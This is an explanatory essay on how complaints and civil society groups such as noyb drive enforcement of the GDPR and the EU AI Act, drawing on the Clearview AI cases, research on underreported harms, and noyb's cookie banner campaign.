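# How Complaints and Civil Society Drive the Enforcement of AI Rules

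## What complaint-driven enforcement is, and the laws it serves

In complaint-driven enforcement, most investigations start with a report from an outsider rather than with the authority's own checks. For example, in May 2021 the digital rights group Homo Digitalis complained to the Greek data protection authority about Clearview AI, an American company that sells access to a facial recognition database. According to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*, the group acted for one person, after Clearview had allegedly failed to meet her request to see her own data. In July 2022 the authority imposed its largest fine ever, €20 million, and ordered Clearview to delete the data of people in Greece. The Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that, by April 2025, Clearview had paid none of the roughly €100 million in fines that European authorities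 had imposed on it, including the Greek fine.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

An authority can also open a case without a complaint, which is called an own-initiative investigation. Most regulators do both, so "complaint-driven" refers to the share of cases that begin with complaints, not to a legal category.

The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) gave the two methods their usual names, police patrols and fire alarms, in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. They were writing about how the United States Congress supervises federal agencies. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings, all of which takes time and money. In a fire alarm system, Congress writes rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies. These rules give them access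 to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help if they want to act together.

According to Magazinnik's MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators prefer alarms for largely selfish reasons. Members of Congress want re-election, so they look for credit and avoid blame. A patrol would spend their time on matters that no voter had raised, whereas an alarm directs them to something their constituents already care about. Interest groups, meanwhile, bear the burden of monitoring. Vague statutes also make alarms attractive. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes on the article, says that legislators state their goals so ambiguously that violations are hard to detect until a third party complains. McCubbins and Schwartz were answering scholars who thought that Congress neglected oversight. They argued that Congress had rationally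 chosen the less burdensome method, and that agencies remained highly accountable under it.

That conclusion has proved more contentious than the distinction itself. Ten years later, when Lupia and McCubbins (1994) returned to it in *Learning from Oversight*, scholars were still divided over whether delegating to better-informed officials amounts to abdication. Magazinnik contrasts the 1984 article with Rachel Potter's book *Bending the Rules*. Potter objects that agencies are not passive, since they respond to the procedures that legislators impose and can write rules that limit their own discretion in convenient ways. The objection also applies to regulators of companies, since an authority that receives complaints has some control over how quickly it handles them and how far it pursues them.

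Legislators rely on an authority to watch technology companies, and the authority relies on complainants to tell it where to look. Complaints also save the authority work. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes how the London charity based its complaints against Clearview on access requests and its own technical and legal analyses, which gave the authorities a starting point.

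Regulators need help from complainants to enforce AI rules. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on the most capable AI models, had 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to effective enforcement. Regulators also make inquiries on their own initiative. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent AI developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which appear to be part of the office's own monitoring rather than a response to any one complaint.

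### From harm to court ruling

A complaint-driven case has seven stages: a harm occurs, someone notices it, someone complains, the complaint is assigned to an authority, the authority investigates, it imposes a sanction, and a court reviews the decision. A case can fail at any stage. The action against Clearview went through all seven.

The harm came from Clearview's software, which searched the web for images containing human faces, more than three billion by the company's own count, and turned them into a biometric database. People can't easily tell whether their photographs are in such a database, so it took access requests, which EU data protection law lets anyone send to a company, to establish what Clearview held. On 27 May 2021 four organisations filed complaints in five countries: Privacy International in the United Kingdom and France, the Hermes Centre in Italy, Homo Digitalis in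 Greece, and noyb, a group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, in Austria. The authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads a cross-border case, but Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so each authority ruled for its own territory.

From there, similar complaints can proceed very differently. By Privacy International's dates, France's authority reached its first decision in six and a half months, while Austria's took almost two years. Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million. France first ordered the company to stop and to delete the data, fined it €20 million when it did not comply, and added €5.2 million in May 2023. Austria found the processing illegal but imposed no fine.

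Only the British authority's fine, of £7.5 million, went to court. A tribunal quashed it in October 2023. Two years later, a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law does apply to Clearview and sent the case back to the lower tribunal, more than four years after the complaint. That same month, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the criminal complaint as a test of whether prosecution can succeed where administrative penalties have struggled.

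### The GDPR and its authorities

The law behind those cases is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018 to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere that target EU residents or collect their personal data. A company may process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, such as consent or the performance of a contract, and faces stricter conditions for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies a person. Individuals have rights to see, correct and erase their data, as well as rights concerning automated decisions. Each of the 27 member states has a data protection authority, independent of its government, which can investigate, issue warnings, ban processing and impose fines. In cross-border cases, one of them acts as lead authority. Ireland's authority has this role for a large share of American technology companies. The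 other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the authorities, makes a binding decision.

*From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) illustrates the effects of this structure with a dispute over Meta. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Meta rewrote the terms of service of Facebook and Instagram to make personalised advertising part of its contract with users, so that it would no longer need their consent. The Irish authority accepted this in its draft decision. Other authorities objected that this reading would reduce the GDPR to a formality, and the Board overruled the Irish position. Ireland then fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the change of terms. Zhou treats the case as evidence that decentralised enforcement yields inconsistent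 law. It is also evidence that the Board can correct a lenient lead authority, although slowly.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Zhou classes the GDPR as a fundamental rights law and the AI Act as a product safety law. In keeping with that classification, the AI Act places duties mainly on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them.

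The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the generation of non-consensual sexual imagery. The list also bans untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases, which closely resembles Clearview's business. The ban would not remove every obstacle to a case against such a company, because the Act covers a provider outside the EU only if it supplies the EU market or someone uses the system's output there, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

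High-risk systems form the tier below the bans. They include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses applicants for credit, as well as the safety components of critical infrastructure and of some regulated products. Their providers must manage risks, check for bias, keep technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment before sale and monitor the system afterwards. Lighter transparency duties apply to other systems. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, deepfakes need a label, and synthetic content needs a machine-readable mark.

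A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Their developers must document the model for the authorities and those companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most capable models may also carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers such as loss of control or help with major cyberattacks. Developers of models that carry this risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft or attack.

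### Who enforces which part

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, calls the arrangement a hybrid. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Responsibility for AI systems is split, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National market surveillance authorities supervise most of the others, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those used by the EU's own institutions. A complaint about a chatbot that a developer built on its own model therefore belongs with the AI Office, while one about a recruitment tool that a small firm built on another company's model belongs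 with a national authority.

The first of these categories has exceptions. Even where one company made both the model and the system, national authorities still oversee systems for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A complainant may therefore need to know who built a system, which model it is built on and what it is used for before she can tell which authority is responsible.

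The AI Act allows large fines. Article 99 sets maximums of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches by companies that make or use AI systems. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the limit for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand access to a model and, in serious cases, ask its developer to withdraw it, but it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the company.

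### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

Not all of these rules apply yet. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The current dates are below.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Since 2 August 2026, by the body responsible for the system |
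| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | By the body responsible for the system |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before that date | Since 2 August 2026, by the AI Office |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks on the output of older systems | By the body responsible for the system |
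| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | By the body responsible for the system |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Mostly by national authorities |

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the duties for hiring and credit systems would have applied on 2 August. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed these duties because the technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. The delay in setting up authorities affects every kind of complaint. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list.

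Because of the postponement, complainants cannot yet cite much of the law they would most naturally use. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the deferred areas. Suppose a CV-sorting program rejects a job applicant in December 2026 and she suspects bias. She may complain to a market surveillance authority if she has grounds to think that someone has breached the Act, but she cannot base the complaint on the duty of providers of high-risk systems to check for bias, because that duty does not apply for another year. She can still invoke the GDPR. She can also invoke the parts of the AI Act that already apply if the facts fit, for instance if a chatbot interviewed her without any notice that it was one.

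The high-risk duties will not apply to systems already on the market by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale by then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but those used by private employers and lenders have no such deadline. Someone who complains in 2028 about an older hiring tool may therefore have to show that its design has changed significantly, which the provider knows but a rejected applicant usually does not.

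## How a harm becomes a complaint

Before a rejected job applicant asks whether an old hiring tool's design has changed, she has to learn that software rejected her, suspect that it treated her unfairly, and decide to do something about it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) calls these steps naming, blaming and claiming.

Naming means recognising that an experience was harmful. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem. Blaming means holding someone else responsible and believing that something could be done, so a grievance about the weather does not count. Claiming means telling the responsible party and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, or delays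 so long that the claimant treats the delay as a refusal, the claim becomes a dispute. Complaints to regulators often come at this point. In Greece, for example, Homo Digitalis complained after Clearview allegedly failed to answer a request for data.

The article offers a framework rather than a survey, but it cites earlier research showing that few injuries become disputes and that most people drop out early. Naming may be the most important step and is the hardest to study, because asking shipyard workers about their symptoms may change what they notice. Felstiner and colleagues add that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to voice a grievance about it. An applicant who receives a standard rejection letter can easily conclude that she was not good enough.

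People do not always take the steps in order. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, which draws on 572 articles that use or cite the framework, describes people moving back and forth between them. In an example from the 1980 article, one woman's successful damages claim changed how others saw what had happened to them. Police had strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop, and after she described her claim on Chicago television, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories.

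### The steps as a multiplication

For a rough calculation, the steps can still be treated as a chain:

complaints = people harmed × share who notice × share of those who identify the cause × share of those who file

Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants. (These figures are invented.) If 5% notice that something went wrong, 500 people remain. If 40% of those trace it to the tool, 200 remain. If 5% of those file a complaint, the authority receives 10, one for every 1,000 people harmed. The table below changes one or two of the percentages at a time.

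| Invented scenario, 10,000 people harmed | Notice | Identify the cause | File | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | 5% | 10 |
| A simpler form doubles filing | 5% | 40% | 10% | 20 |
| Almost nobody notices | 0.1% | 40% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Almost nobody notices, but all who identify the cause file | 0.1% | 40% | 100% | 4 |
| An organisation tests the tool and informs half of those harmed | 50% | 100% | 5% | 250 |

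Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of complaints, and one share close to zero keeps the total low whatever the others are. When only 0.1% notice, only four people know enough to complain, so improving the complaint form cannot raise the total above four.

A single complaint can alert an authority to a problem, so whether it gets any complaints may matter more than how many it gets. If applicants act independently, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of people harmed and p is the product of the three shares. At the starting point, the chance is above 99.99%. If only 0.1% notice, it falls to about 18%, so roughly four out of five tools that each wrongly rejected 10,000 people would never draw a complaint.

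An organisation can change this by testing the tool on everyone's behalf. It might submit thousands of pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's age, then compare the rejection rates. If older applicants are rejected more often, the organisation has noticed the harm and identified its cause without help from any of the people rejected. It can then publish the result, as in the last row of the table, or look for an affected applicant who will let it complain in her name. Similarly, noyb scans websites automatically for breaches of data protection law. However, an outsider cannot easily test a tool that runs inside an employer's recruitment system.

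Small claims courts, fee waivers and legal aid help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. Felstiner and colleagues suspected, but did not show, that if wealth and education influence who gets that far, these reforms may widen the inequality they were supposed to reduce. Later research on workplaces, city repairs and medicines has measured how many complaints are never made and whose they would have been.

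### Complaints and violations at work

American labour law provides the best evidence, because surveys of workers reach people who never complained. In 2008, complaints prompted 76% of investigations by the Wage and Hour Division of the US Department of Labor, which enforces the federal minimum wage and overtime rules (Weil, 2010, *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*). David Weil and Amanda Pyles had earlier estimated, conservatively, that there were about 130 overtime violations for every complaint.

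The ratio of one complaint to 130 violations is not the same in every industry, so an authority that relies on complaints can send its investigators to the wrong places. Weil and Pyles found little overlap between the industries with the most complaints per worker and those with the most violations. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers safety law as well as wages, likewise finds that actual compliance explains only a small part of the variation in complaints.

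Galvin, Round and Fine (2020), in *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement*, applied Weil and Pyles's method to San Francisco's minimum wage. They used the complaints that the city's labour standards office received between 2005 and 2018, and estimated violations from the federal government's monthly labour force survey.

| Industry in San Francisco | Complaints per 10,000 workers | Estimated violations per 10,000 workers | Violations per complaint |
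|---|---|---|---|
| Food services and drinking places | 80 | 2,392 | 30 |
| Construction | 14 | 677 | 49 |
| Food manufacturing | 5 | 1,471 | 293 |
| Social assistance | 2 | 1,524 | 811 |
| Private households | 4 | 5,098 | 1,327 |

Private households, which employ nannies and cleaners, had the highest violation rate of all and one of the lowest complaint rates. An office that relied on complaints would have sent more investigators to construction sites than to private homes. Some workers complained to state or federal agencies instead, which makes the ratios too high, but errors in the survey probably understate violations, which makes the ratios too low. Neither of these main sources of error seems likely to account for a gap as large as that between 30 and 1,327. The figures don't show why workers in some industries rarely complain, but Galvin and colleagues point out that industries with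 many violations and few complaints tend to employ women and immigrants, whereas construction employs more men and has historically been more unionised.

*Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) reports a more recent survey of retail and food service workers, in which most complaints never reached a regulator. Of the workers surveyed, 38% had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5% complained to someone, usually a manager, but only 1.4% went to a state or federal agency, which is about 5% of those who complained at all. The survey links this reluctance to fear of retaliation. Union membership was associated with an eight-fold higher rate of complaints to the government, although unionised workplaces may also differ in other ways.

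*Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) provides stronger evidence that fear suppresses complaints. It examines complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Between 2008 and 2013 the US government extended the Secure Communities programme across the country. Local agencies had to share the fingerprints of people they arrested with the immigration authorities, which raised the risk of deportation. Counties joined at different times, and some industries employ far more Hispanic workers than others, so Grittner and Johnson could compare complaints before and after each county joined, and between industries.

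Grittner and Johnson estimate that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% and raised serious injuries by at least 16% at workplaces where all the workers were Hispanic, relative to workplaces with no Hispanic workers. Violations of safety rules also increased, which suggests that employers spent less on safety once they expected fewer complaints. None of this happened where a union represented the workers. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because the study had no data on the workforce of individual workplaces and used the Hispanic share of each industry's workforce in each county instead.

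This result complicates the formula, which treats the number of people harmed as fixed. If employers take more risks when they expect workers not to complain, a lower filing share also increases the number of people harmed. An authority that took the fall in complaints as a sign of safer workplaces would have missed that they had become more dangerous.

Another reason for silence, besides fear, is that a worker who complains carries the whole risk of retaliation, while any improvement benefits all her colleagues. Grittner and Johnson therefore describe complaints as a public good, which people supply too little of because most of the benefit goes to others.

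### Fallen trees and drug reactions

Reporting a fallen tree to the city carries no such risk, yet here too some people report much sooner than others. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may be slow to report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell these explanations apart without an independent record of the problems. They used the first report to establish that a problem existed, and further reports of the same problem to gauge how readily people there report such things.

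In its simplest form, their estimate divides the number of repeat reports by the time during which residents could have made them, usually from the first report until an inspection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten fallen branches draw 20 repeat reports over a combined 200 days. That is 0.1 reports per branch per day, so a branch lies there for ten days on average before anyone reports it. The calculation assumes reports arrive independently and at a steady rate. The full model also accounts for the type of problem and the degree of risk.

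The team applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between June 2017 and June 2020. For an average-sized tree that posed a serious hazard, the estimated delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Reporting rates for similar problems differed by up to a factor of three between neighbourhoods. Richer, whiter and more densely populated areas with more college graduates tended to report faster. The city's response added to the gap. It resolved the most dangerous problems within two days of their occurrence in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens.

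New Yorkers at least reported dangerous trees much sooner than minor damage. Severity seems to have less effect on whether people report adverse drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of the share of detected reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%. *Why are there deadly drugs?* puts the unreported share as high as 96% for toxic epidermal necrolysis, an extremely serious skin reaction.

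These percentages count only reactions that someone had detected, many of them in hospitals and general practices, where trained staff were present. The losses therefore occurred after someone noticed the reaction, and any reactions that nobody recognised would add to them.

### What planned inspections achieve

An authority can bypass the chain by inspecting without waiting for a complaint. Measuring how well this works is hard because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make inspected firms look more dangerous than the rest. California's safety regulator had randomly chosen some workplaces to inspect, which allowed a fair test. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.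 Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no reduction in employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

A later study of a federal OSHA programme reached a similar figure. The programme focused on workplaces outside construction with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, and it assigned some inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the following five years, a reduction of 9%. Using machine learning, they calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the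 most. Choosing the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well.

Better targeting matters because OSHA could inspect fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016. But any method based on past injuries is limited by gaps in the injury records. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules. Such targeting also misses firms that report injuries inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone badly.

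Both experiments compared planned inspections with no inspection. They show that planned inspections prevent injuries, but because neither compared them with inspections that follow a complaint, they don't show that an authority should stop responding to complaints. Weil recommends combining the two. An authority would sort industries by their complaint and violation rates, investigate more thoroughly when a complaint comes from an industry with many violations and few complaints, and spend less on complaints from industries with few violations. The Department of Labor has moved partway toward this approach. According to *Fair Labor Standards Act*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the department targets low-wage industries whose workers are unlikely to complain. It also declined to pursue about 20% of wage complaints between 2014 and 2019, but did not systematically record why,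 so it could not easily tell whether it was turning away the right ones.

### From workplaces to AI systems

None of these studies concerns AI, so there is no reason to expect their ratios, such as 130 violations per complaint, to hold for hiring software. Some of the mechanisms probably still apply. Employees whose managers use AI to monitor them have the same reasons to fear retaliation as other employees. A complaint about a biased hiring tool also mostly benefits strangers, since the applicant who files it may not get the job even if she wins.

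Harm from AI is likely to be harder to notice than underpayment of wages. A worker knows how many hours she worked and can check her payslip, but a rejected applicant sees only her own decision and can't tell how the tool treated anyone else. Rules that require companies to disclose their use of AI can help people notice a harm, and rights of access to personal data can help them identify its cause. Neither lets an applicant compare her treatment with that of other applicants, which she would need to do to detect bias. Some AI harms, such as a fake intimate image, are immediately obvious to the victim, so the share of harms that victims notice will vary widely by type.

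The duplicate-report method will not help an authority estimate how much hidden bias it is missing. Liu and colleagues designed it for public problems that separate people come across independently, and they say it does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. A rejection is private in the same way. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the method for software bugs, and it might work for a fault that many users of a public chatbot encounter and report separately.

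Complaints could achieve more with AI than with wages in one respect. Each employer who withholds overtime commits a separate violation, but many employers may use the same screening tool. If the authority examines the tool itself and not only the decision about the complainant, one complaint can reveal harm to thousands of people at hundreds of companies. In the invented example, 10 complaints would then be more than enough to reveal the harm.

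Planned inspections might also be cheaper, because an authority with access to a system can run thousands of test applications without visiting a workplace. Deciding which systems to test is harder. OSHA's programme could start from records of injuries at each workplace. To target hiring tools in the same way, an authority would need similar records, such as each tool's rejection rates by age, sex and ethnic origin. Even these would be of little use for dangers that have not yet caused harm.

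## Organisations that file complaints under the GDPR

An organisation that finds a fault in a system still needs a right to complain about it, and the GDPR gives that right first to individuals. Under Article 77, any data subject (a person whose data is processed) can complain if she considers that the processing of her own data breaches the regulation. She can complain where she lives, where she works or where the alleged breach took place, and she does not have to prove damage. The authority must then keep her informed of the progress and outcome, according to legalguide.ie's *Civil Measures*. An engineer who discovers that a lender's scoring program is biased can send the authority a tip, but she cannot file a complaint under Article 77 if the lender has never handled her data.

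Article 80(1) lets a data subject mandate a non-profit to act for her. The organisation must be properly constituted under the law of a member state, have public-interest aims in its statutes and be active in data protection. It can file a complaint, challenge the authority in court or sue the company on her behalf, and it can claim compensation for her if national law allows.

Article 80(2) lets member states allow such organisations to act without a mandate. According to Clifford Chance's *Belgian DPA decision on NOYB cookie complaints* (2025), France has used this option, while Belgium and Austria have not. Germany did not adopt it either, but its consumer and competition laws had long allowed associations to sue in their own name. *Meta Platforms Ireland v. Bundesverband Der Verbraucherzentralen Und Verbraucherverbaende (VZVB) (C.J.E.U.)* (Propp, 2022) describes how the German federation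 of consumer organisations, vzbv, used those laws against Facebook without a mandate from any user. Facebook's App Center had told users that by opening a free game they allowed the game's maker to use their data.

In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR did not bar vzbv's case. An association need only claim that the data processing is liable to affect the rights of identifiable people, without naming any of them or proving that they suffered harm. An association with this power can act on a breach that none of the people affected has noticed, but the GDPR does not let it claim compensation for them without a mandate. Where the law requires a mandate for any action, the organisation must first find at least one affected person willing to sign one.

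### noyb's resources and choice of cases

The most visible user of Article 80(1) is noyb, which filed the Austrian complaint against Clearview. The group's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 20 team members, ten of them on the legal team, and spending of about €1.28 million in 2025, four-fifths of it on staff. By comparison, the Dutch data protection authority had a budget of almost €37 million in 2023. About three-quarters of noyb's €1.56 million income came from its 5,000 or so supporting members and from single donations. Most of the rest came from project and institutional funders, including the Austrian social affairs ministry and the foundation Luminate.

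noyb spent less than €50,000 on external lawyers, court fees and similar project costs. A budget this small can support a large caseload because a complaint usually costs less than a lawsuit, and the authority does much of the work after it is filed. At the end of 2025 noyb had 460 pending cases, or 46 for each member of its legal team. Many of these cases had waited years for a decision. It filed only 21 new complaints in 2025.

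With so few lawyers, noyb has to turn down most potential cases. It receives tips from members, the public and whistleblowers, and its lawyers also look for cases. Its published criteria favour cases that directly affect as many people as possible, for instance because a whole industry follows the same practice. They also favour cases that noyb is likely to win, since it is spending donors' money and a defeat can set back the wider cause. A case should achieve a lot for the effort, which leads noyb to "target the biggest players". It also considers strategy, including the timing, the country and the choice of complainant, and tracks which authorities and courts have low fees, short processing times and expertise.

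noyb accepts more risk in what it calls standard-setting cases, which aim for a ruling by the Court of Justice or the European Data Protection Board on a disputed point of law. The fight over Meta's attempt to justify personalised advertising as part of its contract with users was one of these. It began with complaints that noyb filed on the day the GDPR took effect. In enforcement cases, by contrast, noyb considers the law clear and wants authorities to apply it. It often files these in bulk, as it did with 101 complaints about data transfers to the United States.

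noyb's published criteria partly make up for a weakness of individual complaints. Someone who loses a few seconds to a misleading consent form has little reason to complain to an authority, but the same form may affect millions of people, so noyb is more likely to take it up. The criteria work against someone who suffers serious harm from an obscure company. Suppose a regional employer uses a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects 30 people. The case would affect few people, the company would hold the evidence, and a win might change nothing elsewhere. The criteria do not include how severely each person is harmed. noyb did represent a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, but that complaint concerned one of the world's most widely used AI products and a fault that could affect anyone.

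Evidence also influences which complaints organisations file. Many of noyb's 2025 complaints concern companies' failure to answer access requests properly, which a complainant can prove with her own correspondence. Access requests can uncover other breaches too. One user learned through repeated requests that TikTok held data about his use of Grindr, a gay dating app, although he had never agreed to share it.

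Pooled access requests might reveal bias that a single request cannot. In June 2025 noyb asked people in Austria to let it obtain their data from the credit agency CRIF, and more than 2,400 agreed. The first evaluation, of over 28,000 scores, found that CRIF rated men significantly lower than women, and people in cities lower than people in the countryside. The volunteers were not a random sample, and a difference between groups does not show that the scores are wrong. noyb therefore enlisted a professor of financial mathematics to compare the scores with people's actual finances before it decided whether to bring a collective action. Rejected job applicants could also pool their data if they knew which tool had assessed them and could obtain their scores.

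### noyb's share of the fines

noyb's influence looks largest when measured in fines. In noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), the group counted €4.29 billion in GDPR fines between 2018 and 2023 and attributed €1.69 billion of them, or 39%, to its own litigation. By the end of 2025 it put its own total at about €2 billion.

The 39% depends almost entirely on two cases against Meta, which ended in fines of almost €1.6 billion. Without them, noyb's share would be roughly 4%, or about €0.1 billion of the remaining €2.7 billion. noyb's results are therefore better described as two very large successes and a number of much smaller ones than as a steady share of enforcement.

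noyb is the source for its own totals, but other figures allow a rough check. The law firm DLA Piper puts all GDPR fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion, as Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds* (2026) reports. Measured against that total, noyb's €2 billion comes to 28%. The growth in noyb's own figure since 2023 is also plausible, because it roughly matches the €325 million that France's authority fined Google in 2025 over advertising emails in Gmail and cookie consent, after a complaint by noyb. By the figures in PPC Land, a trade news site, that one fine made up two-thirds of all French data protection fines that year.

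It is harder to check whether a fine "results from" noyb's work. The larger Meta fine, €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, ended an inquiry that the Irish authority had formally opened on its own initiative in 2020. That inquiry stemmed from a complaint that Max Schrems had made in 2013, four years before he founded noyb. Schrems clearly helped to bring about the fine, but a count of cases by formal origin would not include it among those that resulted from complaints.

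In 2025, noyb complained to Lithuania's data protection authority about Whitebridge, a company that sells reports on people. The authority decided that the problem might affect many others, so it opened its own investigation and stopped examining the complaint. Figures on own-initiative investigations can therefore understate how much authorities rely on complainants.

noyb acknowledges that authorities have not yet collected many of the fines it counts, because appeals are pending. Some of those appeals became easier to pursue in February 2026, when the Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp could challenge a binding decision of the European Data Protection Board directly in the EU courts. According to LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026), the ruling clears the way for stalled actions by Meta and TikTok.

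### Other complainants

noyb shares some of its successes. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, collected mandates from about 10,000 people for a complaint against Google in May 2018. noyb complained at the same time, and in January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million for failing to inform users properly and obtain valid consent to personalised advertising. Privacy International and noyb both complained about Criteo, a French advertising company that tracks people across websites, and the French authority fined it €40 million in June 2023. Adding up the fines that each group claims would therefore count some of them twice.

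The Polish foundation Panoptykon was one of several complainants against IAB Europe, an industry association whose technical standard records people's consent choices and passes them on to advertisers. In February 2022 the Belgian authority fined the association €250,000 and ordered it to bring the standard into line with the GDPR. Because so many websites used the standard, the order could affect far more companies than a large fine on a single company would.

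In Germany, consumer associations can also take data protection breaches to court, as the Federal Court of Justice confirmed in March 2025 when it ruled for vzbv in the App Center case. Some groups get results without a fine. *Enforcement phase begins for EU digital laws* (Linkomies, 2024) cites the successful action by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, against LinkedIn's use of sensitive data to target advertisements.

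Under Article 80(1), a single mandate is enough to file a complaint, so La Quadrature du Net did not need 10,000. noyb made full use of this rule in its campaign against cookie banners, the pop-up windows in which websites ask visitors to accept tracking.

### The cookie banner project

noyb (2021) announced the project on 31 May 2021. Its software scanned websites for several types of unlawful banner, such as those with no button to reject tracking. noyb chose which sites to pursue by the law that applied to them, their number of visitors, the consent software they used and the breaches it had detected. A lawyer reviewed each site, and the software generated a draft complaint. noyb then emailed the draft to the company with instructions for changing the settings, and gave it a month to comply before filing a formal complaint.

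The first drafts went to 560 websites in 33 countries. In August, noyb (2021) reported what had changed on the 516 sites in its first batch. The starting figures below come from the launch announcement.

| Problem | Share of sites with the problem in May 2021 | Share of those that fixed it within about a month |
|---|---|---|
| No "reject" option on the first page | 81% | 42% |
| Misleading colours or contrast | 73% | 46% |
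| No easy way to withdraw consent | 90% | 18% |

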